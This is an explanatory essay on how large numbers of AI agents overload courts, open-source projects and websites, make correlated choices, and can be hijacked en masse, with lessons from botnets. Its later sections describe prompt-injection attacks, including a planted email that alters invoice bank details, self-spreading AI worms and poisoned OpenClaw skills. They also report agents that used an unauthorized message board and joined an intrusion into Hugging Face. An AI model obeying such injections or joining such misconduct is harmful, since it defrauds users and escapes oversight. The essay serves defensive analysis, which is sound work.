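In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent the maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that they confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found no bug in three. The last report had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Nearly all the reports were useful in some way, but almost two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for attention. *High volume AI vulnerability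 reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides from an October talk, cites an estimate by the security company Contrast Security that scanning one large application with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 in staff time to review at half an hour each. Contrast Security sells products for this problem, but its arithmetic is sound, and on these figures reviewing would cost about 400 times as much as scanning.

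Websites face a similar imbalance when software reads their pages. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting data for AI. Bots made about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the traffic that took the most resources to serve. People tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those close to its readers. Bots also read obscure pages, which must come from its main data centers.

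In 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month from Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, and cost it more than $5,000. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily download traffic fell by about 75 percent. Companies ran most of these crawlers for their own purposes. A billion personal agents that each look up a few obscure pages a day would create the same kind of load, but a site that blocked them would turn away people with ordinary questions.

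Coding agents add another kind of work, because a person has to review the changes they propose. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg notes a steep rise in AI-assisted contributions to curl. He suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents wrote, so a maintainer may be the first person to think them through.

### An overloaded service or a neglected right

TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that British public bodies are struggling with an "AI clog". People who use AI to write to these bodies get advice that only wealthier people used to have, but their letters keep caseworkers with no extra budget from finishing the day's work.

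Like the store with the price-match policy, many public services can afford their promises only because some people never claim. Schmitz and colleagues point out that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain paperwork that discourages applicants, and that Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on past rates of take-up. If an agent helps a family finally claim a benefit they are entitled to, the system is working as the law requires. Georgetown Law similarly objects to calling people without lawyers a burden on the courts, since AI may be the only help they can afford.

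The outcomes of the new requests give some indication of which description fits better. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared federal complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with other complaints filed without a lawyer. The AI-flagged complaints cited more legal authorities and came more often from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. Schmitz and colleagues also found no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances in German social courts.

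A dismissal doesn't prove that the plaintiff had no case. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and some presumably presented good claims badly. AI seems to have made lawsuits easier to start but not much easier to win. Most of the reports to curl are correct, so the main problem there is finding enough people to act on them.

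Valid requests can strain a service more than invalid ones. A caseworker can reject a hopeless claim in minutes, while a valid one may need an investigation and a payment. A tenant with a dangerous boiler may also wait longer because other tenants in the same queue have learned to complain about a slow lift. Both complaints can be justified, so a service that wants to protect the first tenant has to sort by urgency. Checking who used AI wouldn't show which complaint is more urgent.

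### Responses, and whom they shut out

Governments responded explicitly in 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with a small change. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made requests harder to submit in 14, and redesigned part of a service in 13. Organizations outside government have tried similar measures.

| Response | Example | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
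| Charge a fee | Australia considered one for freedom-of-information requests | People with little money or small claims |
| Close or block a channel | Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses during a public consultation | People who share an address with a heavy sender |
| Limit length or require a template | Some British public bodies have done both | People with complicated cases |
| Cap requests per person | curl allows each contributor two open proposals | Reliable people who contribute a lot |
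| Raise the bar | curl now rejects more trivial vulnerabilities | Users who depend on unusual features |
| Use AI to process requests | Wiltshire Council is considering AI summaries and draft replies | People whose letters the software misreads |

A fee is quick to introduce, but it doesn't separate good claims from bad ones. If an office charges $50, someone with a 50 percent chance of winning $80 will stay away because they can expect only $40, while someone with a 2 percent chance of winning $5,000 can expect $100 and will still file. Refunding the fee to winners would make the small claim worth filing again, since its expected cost would fall to $25, but the claimant would still need $50 up front. In many places, the law also forbids charging people to apply for welfare.

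Australia's government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues list these fees among several responses that appear effective, but elsewhere in the paper they say only that the government has considered them. They also did not measure the effect of any response, so although the Australian case shows how readily a government turns to fees, it isn't evidence that fees work.

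Closing a channel relieves the overload immediately, but it also keeps out the people the service exists for. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped accepting any, as Shah and Levy recount. Accepting only in-person visits has a similar effect on people who are disabled, live far away or can't take time off work. Blocking only agents would most harm people who need one because they struggle with official language.

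A more precise measure can work when much of the surge comes from one source. In the Netherlands, companies collected fees for filing objections to property tax valuations on behalf of homeowners. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of requests, but homeowners could still object themselves.

Even with these measures, the requests that get through may still be long. A word limit shortens them, and it may shut out fewer people now than it once did, because an agent can cut a 40-page complaint to two pages. Some people will need more room, so an office could accept a short summary first and ask for the evidence later.

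Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public and only serious ones in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expects each report to take as much work as before, but hopes more people will share it. The policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before a fix is available. Stenberg considered dismissing all the least serious reports, but if curl declines to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will register it.

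AI can also raise a service's capacity. If summaries reduced handling time by 20 percent, the office in the queue example could handle 125 cases a day instead of 100. With 105 arrivals a day, the mean time would return to its pre-surge level of 0.05 days. But a summary can leave out a crucial detail, such as a mention of a child at risk on page 30. Many countries also restrict automated decisions by law. Staff would still have to check the facts and decide each case, which limits how much time the software can save.

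Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to turn first to fees and other obstacles, because a redesign can take years and an overloaded office needs relief within weeks. They recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, clarify which responses are legal, and build digital identity into those services so that they can enforce a limit per person. The most thorough redesign would remove the need to apply. For example, a railway knows which trains ran late and who bought many of the tickets, so it could send refunds automatically and have far fewer claims to check, although it would also have to pay passengers who would never have claimed.

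## When millions of agents run on the same model and choose alike

The surges at courts and ombudsmen came from many people who each had a reason to write. Agents can also crowd a service because they respond alike. When many agents share a model, a prompt or a source of information, they often make the same choice at the same moment and tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers call this correlated behavior.

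### Why a million agents don't average out a shared mistake

Suppose a million agents each book a medical appointment, and each has a 1 percent chance of confusing the day and the month. On average, 10,000 patients get a wrong date. How badly this disrupts the clinics depends on how far the number of wrong dates on a given day can stray from that average.

Let p be the chance that an agent errs, N the number of agents, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If errors are independent, ρ is 0, and if all agents always err together, it is 1. Each agent has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of agents has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that err:

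variance = p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The 1/N term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the term with ρ does not. For a million agents with p at 1 percent, the square root of the variance (the standard deviation) comes to:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the share | In agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percentage points | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 points | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 points | 31,000 |

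When ρ is 0.1, the share varies about as much as it would among ten independent agents, and increasing the number of agents from a million to a billion would hardly change that.

A deviation of three points around an average of 1 percent means that most days are ordinary and a few are terrible. Suppose that on nine days in ten the agents err independently, and about 10,000 patients get a wrong date. On the tenth day, all the agents encounter the same new booking form, with a 99 percent chance that they all read it correctly and a 1 percent chance that they all misread it. This gives a ρ of exactly 0.1. Over a thousand days, the clinics would average 900 ordinary days, 99 perfect ones, and one on which all million patients get a wrong date. The average is still 10,000 wrong dates a day, so someone who tested agents one at a time would see nothing unusual.

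### How alike the models are

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized this concern in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture". In their model, employers can rank applicants with one shared algorithm or with less accurate evaluators who err independently. Each employer may do better by adopting the algorithm, yet all of them can end up worse off than if nobody had. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker while its correlated failures reduce overall welfare.

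Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models were more likely to pick the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies.

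Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, though, and good human recruiters would also have rejected them.

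Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 can't be used as ρ in the formula above, and it probably overstates the problem. Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who knew nothing and always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

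Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and a single model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they responded to the same request. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river.

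In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the broader objection that two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the adjustment can also hide real sameness. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions and found almost no correlation. More correlation appeared once other companies' models were added.

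The cause of the agreement makes little difference to the clinics. If a form is so confusing that every model misreads it, they still get a million wrong dates. The cause matters more to someone who hopes to reduce the risk by mixing models, because mixing won't help with a form that they all misread.

### Advice that is best for one driver and bad for all

Crowding can happen even if no agent makes a mistake. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect the same towns. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road, and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes. If half the drivers took the wide road, their trip would still take 60 minutes, but the other half would need only 30, for an average of 45.

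Selfish choices thus make total travel time 60/45, or 4/3, of the best possible. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the ratio is never higher on any road network where travel time rises in a straight line with traffic. If travel time rises more steeply, the ratio can be much higher. Suppose the narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers on it, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full. The best split would send 79 percent of drivers along it, for an average trip of 17 minutes across both roads, but selfish drivers would still all take the narrow road, and each trip would last 60 minutes.

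Navigation apps already give millions of drivers this kind of advice. In 2016 Jérôme Thai and colleagues modeled traffic in Los Angeles and found that greater use of such apps moved more cars onto small local roads. Two years later Leonia, a New Jersey town near a busy bridge to Manhattan, closed dozens of its streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. An app that updates often can also relieve traffic by directing drivers to less crowded roads. Whether it helps depends on how many drivers follow the same suggestion before the app detects the new jam.

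### Experiments with roads, servers and fish

Language models can do worse than selfish drivers. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every day. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. After a warning was added that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road, about 96 percent of the agents avoided the named road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

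The agents kept this up for 100 rounds, although an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Because travel time rose linearly with traffic, drivers who each chose the fastest road for themselves would have had a total travel time at most a third above the optimum. The agents' total was 58 percent above it because they all made the same wrong prediction about the others.

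Groups of only people, given the same warning, averaged about 62 minutes per trip. Some people habitually followed the warning and others habitually went against it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If the agents had been driving real cars, the people who delegated to them would have had long trips, and the others would have had quick ones because the agents left a road empty.

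The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the warning, trips averaged about 92 minutes for GPT-5.4 mini, but between 70 and 75 when it could reason before choosing. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning, and their trips averaged about 92 minutes. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged the agents to second-guess one another.

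The same team later tested whether agents spread out any better after learning that capacity has increased. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one last chance to send a job to one of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two, and a shared record showed that A had just recovered from a failure. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every job to A, which completed six while B sat idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead overloaded B. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 74 percent, the servers would have completed 7.4 jobs on average, more than they did with any of the models.

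When Ezaki and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Luna only six jobs, or a second round to try again, crowding no longer did any harm. Spare capacity therefore protects against correlated choices, much as it protects a public office against a surge of letters.

When agents share a resource that can run out, they need to limit how much they take as well as spread out. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, includes a lake with 100 tons of fish and five agents that decide each month how much to catch. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most groups emptied the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, so one might expect better models to solve the problem.

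The strongest models in GovSim did better than the rest, but later work is less encouraging. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents share a limited resource. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 percent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 percent. Agents choosing at random, with probabilities matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it only 26 to 31 percent of the time. Both groups did clearly worse than chance, but they did not always play under the same conditions, so the gap between them is weak evidence that larger models do worse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

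Users' instructions may matter more than the model's ability. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each picked a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Users then tended to copy others whose agents had earned more. When agents played in groups of four, total earnings settled at between 57 and 91 percent of the possible range, depending on the game. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents, and earnings fell to between 4 and 23 percent. Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of cooperators, who earned enough for others to copy them, but a large group rarely consists entirely of cooperators by chance. Real users see one another's earnings less clearly and may be slower to change, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect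 than of its size.

### Agents that buy, sell and set prices

When competing sellers' agents choose alike, the sellers can profit at buyers' expense. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they could not communicate with each other, yet they kept prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

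Some evidence comes from a real market, though for older pricing software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German gas stations after such software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted it.

Personal agents could extend price coordination to sellers who have never hired a pricing consultant. If two thousand people in a city rent out rooms and ask the same model what to charge, they may all hold out for a high price without any agreement among them. Competition law mostly requires an agreement, so it fits this case badly.

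Buyers' agents could push prices down by comparing every offer, but they don't always compare them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents to order meals and home repairs. Under ideal search conditions, the best models got customers close to the best possible deals, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. This habit does little harm in one shopper's agent, but if most shoppers' agents share it, businesses will compete to answer quickly and have less reason to improve their offers.

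### Deposits and trading

Regulators have studied correlated behavior longest in finance, where similar strategies caused damage well before language models. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares, and held similar ones, lost heavily within days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one fund had probably sold a large portfolio quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares the others held and led them to sell too.

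The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make markets move together. In 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. That same year Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said AI agents could increase herding.

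These warnings mainly concern financial firms, but personal agents could bring the same problem to ordinary bank accounts. Banks lend out deposits for years at a time because they expect most customers to leave their money alone. That expectation fails if agents check interest rates every morning and move their users' savings for an extra half a percent. It fails faster if millions of agents interpret the same worrying headline in the same way. Even without agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day in March 2023. Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to flee a failing bank, but agents would still have a reason to move savings to a bank with a better rate.

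The likelihood of any of this remains uncertain. The Financial Stability Board said that regulators lacked data on how firms use AI. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a constructed scenario in which trading agents herd in an electricity market. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* tells a story, labeled as fiction, in which millions of retail investors' agents help upset the markets in July 2028.

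In a 2025 Federal Reserve study, however, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee found that language models herded less than people do in classic tests of herding among traders. The models relied more on their own private information, though they could still be led to herd when told to maximize profit. The tests also gave each trader different private information, whereas personal agents that read the same news would have less of their own to rely on.

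### Will different users make their agents different?

Agents that share a model will often behave differently because they serve people with different goals, budgets and histories. But these differences reduce crowding only if they change the choice that causes it. A vegetarian's agent and a steak lover's agent won't book the same restaurant, though they may still send both diners down the same road into town.

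In the road experiment, each agent had its own travel history and one of three descriptions of how much its user minded delays, but this made little difference. In groups of 20 that received the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. However, the differences between the agents were mild, and real users' agents would have far more personal information to act on.

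The server experiment tested more directly whether different inputs are enough to make agents choose differently. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without explaining its purpose. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, Sol's average number of completed jobs rose from 6 to 7.25, and Gemini improved to the same level. When all nine had the same number, Sol did worse than with no number. Claude Haiku sent every job to server A regardless, and Luna sent nearly every job there.

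A label that only tells agents apart may not help either. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) told one of two identical agents that it was the leader and the other that it was the follower, then had them collect objects that only one agent could take at a time. With randomness turned off, they kept reaching for the same object and never finished. The pair did much better when each agent worked out a division of labor for the whole team and took the part that matched its role. In GovSim, the total catch was 400 with this method, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another.

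Differences between users would also have to be very large to make a million agents behave independently. If they cut ρ from 0.1 to 0.001, the standard deviation in the clinic example would fall from 31,000 wrong dates to 3,100, which is still 31 times the figure for independent errors. None of these experiments gave the same message to a population that mixed several models, though Ezaki and colleagues suggest it as a next step.

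Providers could also vary their agents' choices deliberately, by giving them different information or having them choose at random between options that are nearly equally good. In the road game, trips were quickest when about a quarter of the agents received the warning and the rest saw only the previous day's travel times. With the two servers, a user loses nothing when their agent chooses differently, because an agent that picks B while the others crowd into A is sure to finish its job. On Pigou's roads, though, someone has to take the 60-minute route so that others can arrive in 30, and a user whose agent volunteered for it might reasonably switch to a different agent.

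## Agents hijacked in large numbers, and what fighting botnets taught

Agents that run on the same model can crowd onto one road even without an attacker. Their similarity also makes them easier to hijack in large numbers.

Suppose a plumber's agent reads incoming email and sends out invoices. A message arrives with an ordinary question about a boiler and an instruction meant for the agent. If the agent obeys it, the next hundred customers may get invoices with a stranger's bank details. They will probably pay, because the invoices come from the plumber's real address. The plumber has done nothing wrong and may not find out for weeks.

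### How an outsider takes over someone's agent

A prompt injection is text from a third party that misleads a model into following instructions its user never gave. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, in which a fake message tricks a person. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI companies, says the problem arises because trusted instructions and untrusted data are not clearly separated. The plumber's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to obey.

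Developers train models to do this better. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses before a model's wider release (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*). But OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025).

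A hijack can last if the agent saves the planted instruction as a note in its memory, because it may act on the note long after the original email is gone. Attackers can also use malicious add-ons, which can both run harmful code on the user's computer and feed instructions to the model.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a proposal never to give one agent all three, but the plumber's agent needs them to do its job.

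A large set of hijacked agents would resemble a botnet, which is a network of hijacked machines controlled by someone other than their owners. In both cases the owners are innocent, other people trust what was hijacked, and an attacker can exploit the same flaw in every copy. But a botnet operator has to install software that can send spam or steal passwords. An agent can already write email, log in to accounts and spend money.

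### The condition for an epidemic

An attacker can hijack many agents without any of them infecting another. If a poisoned web page reaches a million agents a day and works on one in a thousand, the attacker gains a thousand agents a day until somebody takes the page down. An attack that spreads from agent to agent is harder to stop because there is no single page to remove.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses in the early 1990s. They found that an infection persists only above a threshold set by how often machines make contact and how fast they are cured, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarizes. The usual measure is R, the average number of other agents that one hijacked agent goes on to hijack:

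R = agents reached per day × chance that each is hijacked × days until cleanup

Suppose messages from a hijacked agent reach five other agents a day, one in ten of those is hijacked, and cleanup takes six days. Each hijacked agent then leads to 5 × 0.1 × 6 = 3 more, so R is 3. The second round adds nine, and the tenth adds about 59,000. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and one hijacked agent leads to a total of 1/(1 − R), counting itself, which is ten when R is 0.9.

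| Change | R |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Agents reach 1.5 others a day instead of five | 0.9 |
| Cleanup takes a day and a half instead of six days | 0.75 |
| A fix protects 70 percent of agents | 0.9 |
| Agents run four equally common models, and the attack works on one | 0.75 |
| Agents reach four others a day, 8 percent fall for it, and cleanup takes three days | 0.96 |

The last row combines three weaker measures, none of which would be enough alone. A fix used alone has to protect more than 1 − 1/R of all agents, which is two-thirds when R is 3 and 95 percent when R is 20.

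The row for varied models assumes that agents meet at random. If everyone in an office uses the same model, R inside that office stays near 3. An average R can also be misleading when a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. In networks with extremely well-connected members, the threshold for an infection to persist falls toward zero.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread between personal assistants that cannot communicate directly. In its simulations, people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, then shared the files with one another. The researchers planted an attack in a few files. An assistant that read one of these could store the attack in its memory and later copy it into a file it wrote for its user. Another person's assistant would then read that file.

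In groups of 30 assistants, each one hijacked early on hijacked an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The attack eventually reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent of those running two open models. The average number of others each hijacked assistant hijacked, R, then fell below 1 as the attack ran out of new assistants to reach.

Slightly more than half of the hijacked assistants passed the attack to nobody, while the 20 percent that spread it most caused 69 percent of the transmissions. Preventing those transmissions alone would cut an R of 2.1 to about 0.65. Defenders can't know in advance exactly which assistants will spread it most, but the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read in their group, so when effort is limited it makes sense to screen widely shared files first.

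Files also kept spreading the attack after the assistant that wrote them had moved on. One file kept hijacking new readers for 41 time steps and directly or indirectly caused most of the infections in its group. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the next infected file could hijack the assistant again. "Days until cleanup" therefore has to include the time spent finding the infected files.

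The experiments gave the attacker fairly favorable conditions. Every assistant in a group ran the same model, and the software around it didn't screen what entered memory or where files went. The main version of the attack also needed assistants to be able to send files to an outside server, which a list of approved destinations would prevent. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model. Luna took 4,002 development runs. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, but caution that the attack might have succeeded with a larger budget.

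A simple filter on memory caught every infected note from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that resembled instructions. Users often want an agent to remember instructions, so a filter with that error rate would be a nuisance.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The first large test outside the laboratory came in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free program that runs a personal agent on the user's own computer. Users can extend it with skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. He found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, and 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. According to SC Media, the instructions for those skills had users install other software first, which on Windows recorded their keystrokes.

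Other counts are similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reported almost 400 fake tools for trading cryptocurrency. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, analyzed more than 3,016 skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds, though it noted that many flagged skills were only badly written. The counts probably overlap, and they measure how many bad skills were available, not how many people installed one.

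Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January. Within days it claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but a review found only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each. MacCleery (2026) recounts in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* that security researchers soon found a flaw that let anyone impersonate the agents or send commands directly into their sessions. Within 72 hours, 506 posts carried prompt injections. Some told agents to transfer money, and others planted instructions for later. MacCleery writes that people lost money, but does not separate losses to injections from losses to ordinary cryptocurrency scams on the site.

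With both the skills and the Moltbook posts, attackers put poisoned text or code where many agents would find it. Neither attack needed one agent to infect another. Such attacks can still do a lot of damage, but the marketplace or website hosting the poisoned material can remove it.

In February, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a few OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues report in *Agents of Chaos* that agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. The researchers had ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations and given the agents unusually broad powers, so the study is better evidence of what a careless setup allows than of what happens to a typical user.

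### Have self-spreading attacks left the laboratory?

Researchers have built several AI worms. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network and succeeded in 64.5 percent of 1,800 trials. Malicious skills had the highest success rate, at 81 percent. The attack survived up to five hops from agent to agent, and weakened mainly because the models reworded it. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes another research prototype, which learns as it spreads.

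OpenAI found a milder form while training its own models. In September, the company disclosed that agents had copied injections into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In the simplest case, an email got an agent to answer in Spanish and include the injection in its reply, according to the Chinese trade outlet 电脑商情在线 (2026). OpenAI saw no effect outside simulations and no sign of such attacks in real incidents. It now trains new models to resist them.

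No one has documented a self-spreading prompt injection among ordinary users' agents. The closest real events happened in 2026 and involved no hijacker. OpenAI agents working on separate tests began sharing information on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 took part, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, suggest that a few agents may have started the misconduct and others copied it. To test whether this is plausible, they told agents to continue prohibited work that another agent had left unfinished. The agents took prohibited actions in 40 to 95 percent of these cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks. But Wu and colleagues point out that the agents on the message board might have discovered the misconduct independently, and that the experiments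 don't demonstrate an outbreak.

There may have been no outbreaks so far partly because few people have agents. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, argues that attackers may be collecting target lists and waiting until most people let AI read their messages. He offers no direct evidence that anyone is waiting, but an attack would spread more easily once more people had agents. In the example above, R was 3 because all five recipients had agents. If only one recipient in ten had one, R would be 0.3 and the attack would die out. Once more than a third had agents, the same attack would spread, even if the agents were no easier to fool.

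### How defenders fought botnets

Conficker showed that a botnet's computers can stay infected after its operators are gone. It began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, and it infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Each infected computer checked a changing list of web addresses for orders, at first 250 new ones a day and later 50,000. A coalition of companies and domain registries took control of those addresses before the operators could use them, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet.

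Cleaning the computers went much worse. In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years. National centers set up to help people remove such infections had no visible effect on it. The infection seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced old Windows XP computers.

Seizing control servers often stopped a botnet only temporarily. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. In April they used its update system to delete it from infected computers. By November it was back, at first spreading through machines that another botnet had already infected.

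Mirai, which appeared in 2016, attacked home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying a short list of factory passwords. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found in 2017 that it had infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. In October 2016, an attack from Mirai devices on the internet company Dyn made sites such as Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but they had already published the code, and other criminals were building their own versions.

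Some measures lasted longer because they removed something attackers needed. Many infected home computers sent spam directly through port 25, a numbered channel that mail servers use to pass messages to one another. Few households needed port 25, because most sent their mail through an email provider on a different port. Brazil topped a widely used list of spam-sending addresses in 2009 and fell out of the top ten after its internet providers blocked the port for home customers. The block still works, but it stops only spam sent through port 25, and criminals can still use infected machines to overload websites.

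Internet providers were also well placed to find infected customers. Van Eeten and colleagues studied the sources of spam in 2010 and found that the networks of 50 providers held about half of all infected machines worldwide. The number of infected machines differed more than tenfold between providers of similar size, which suggests that a provider's own practices made a large difference.

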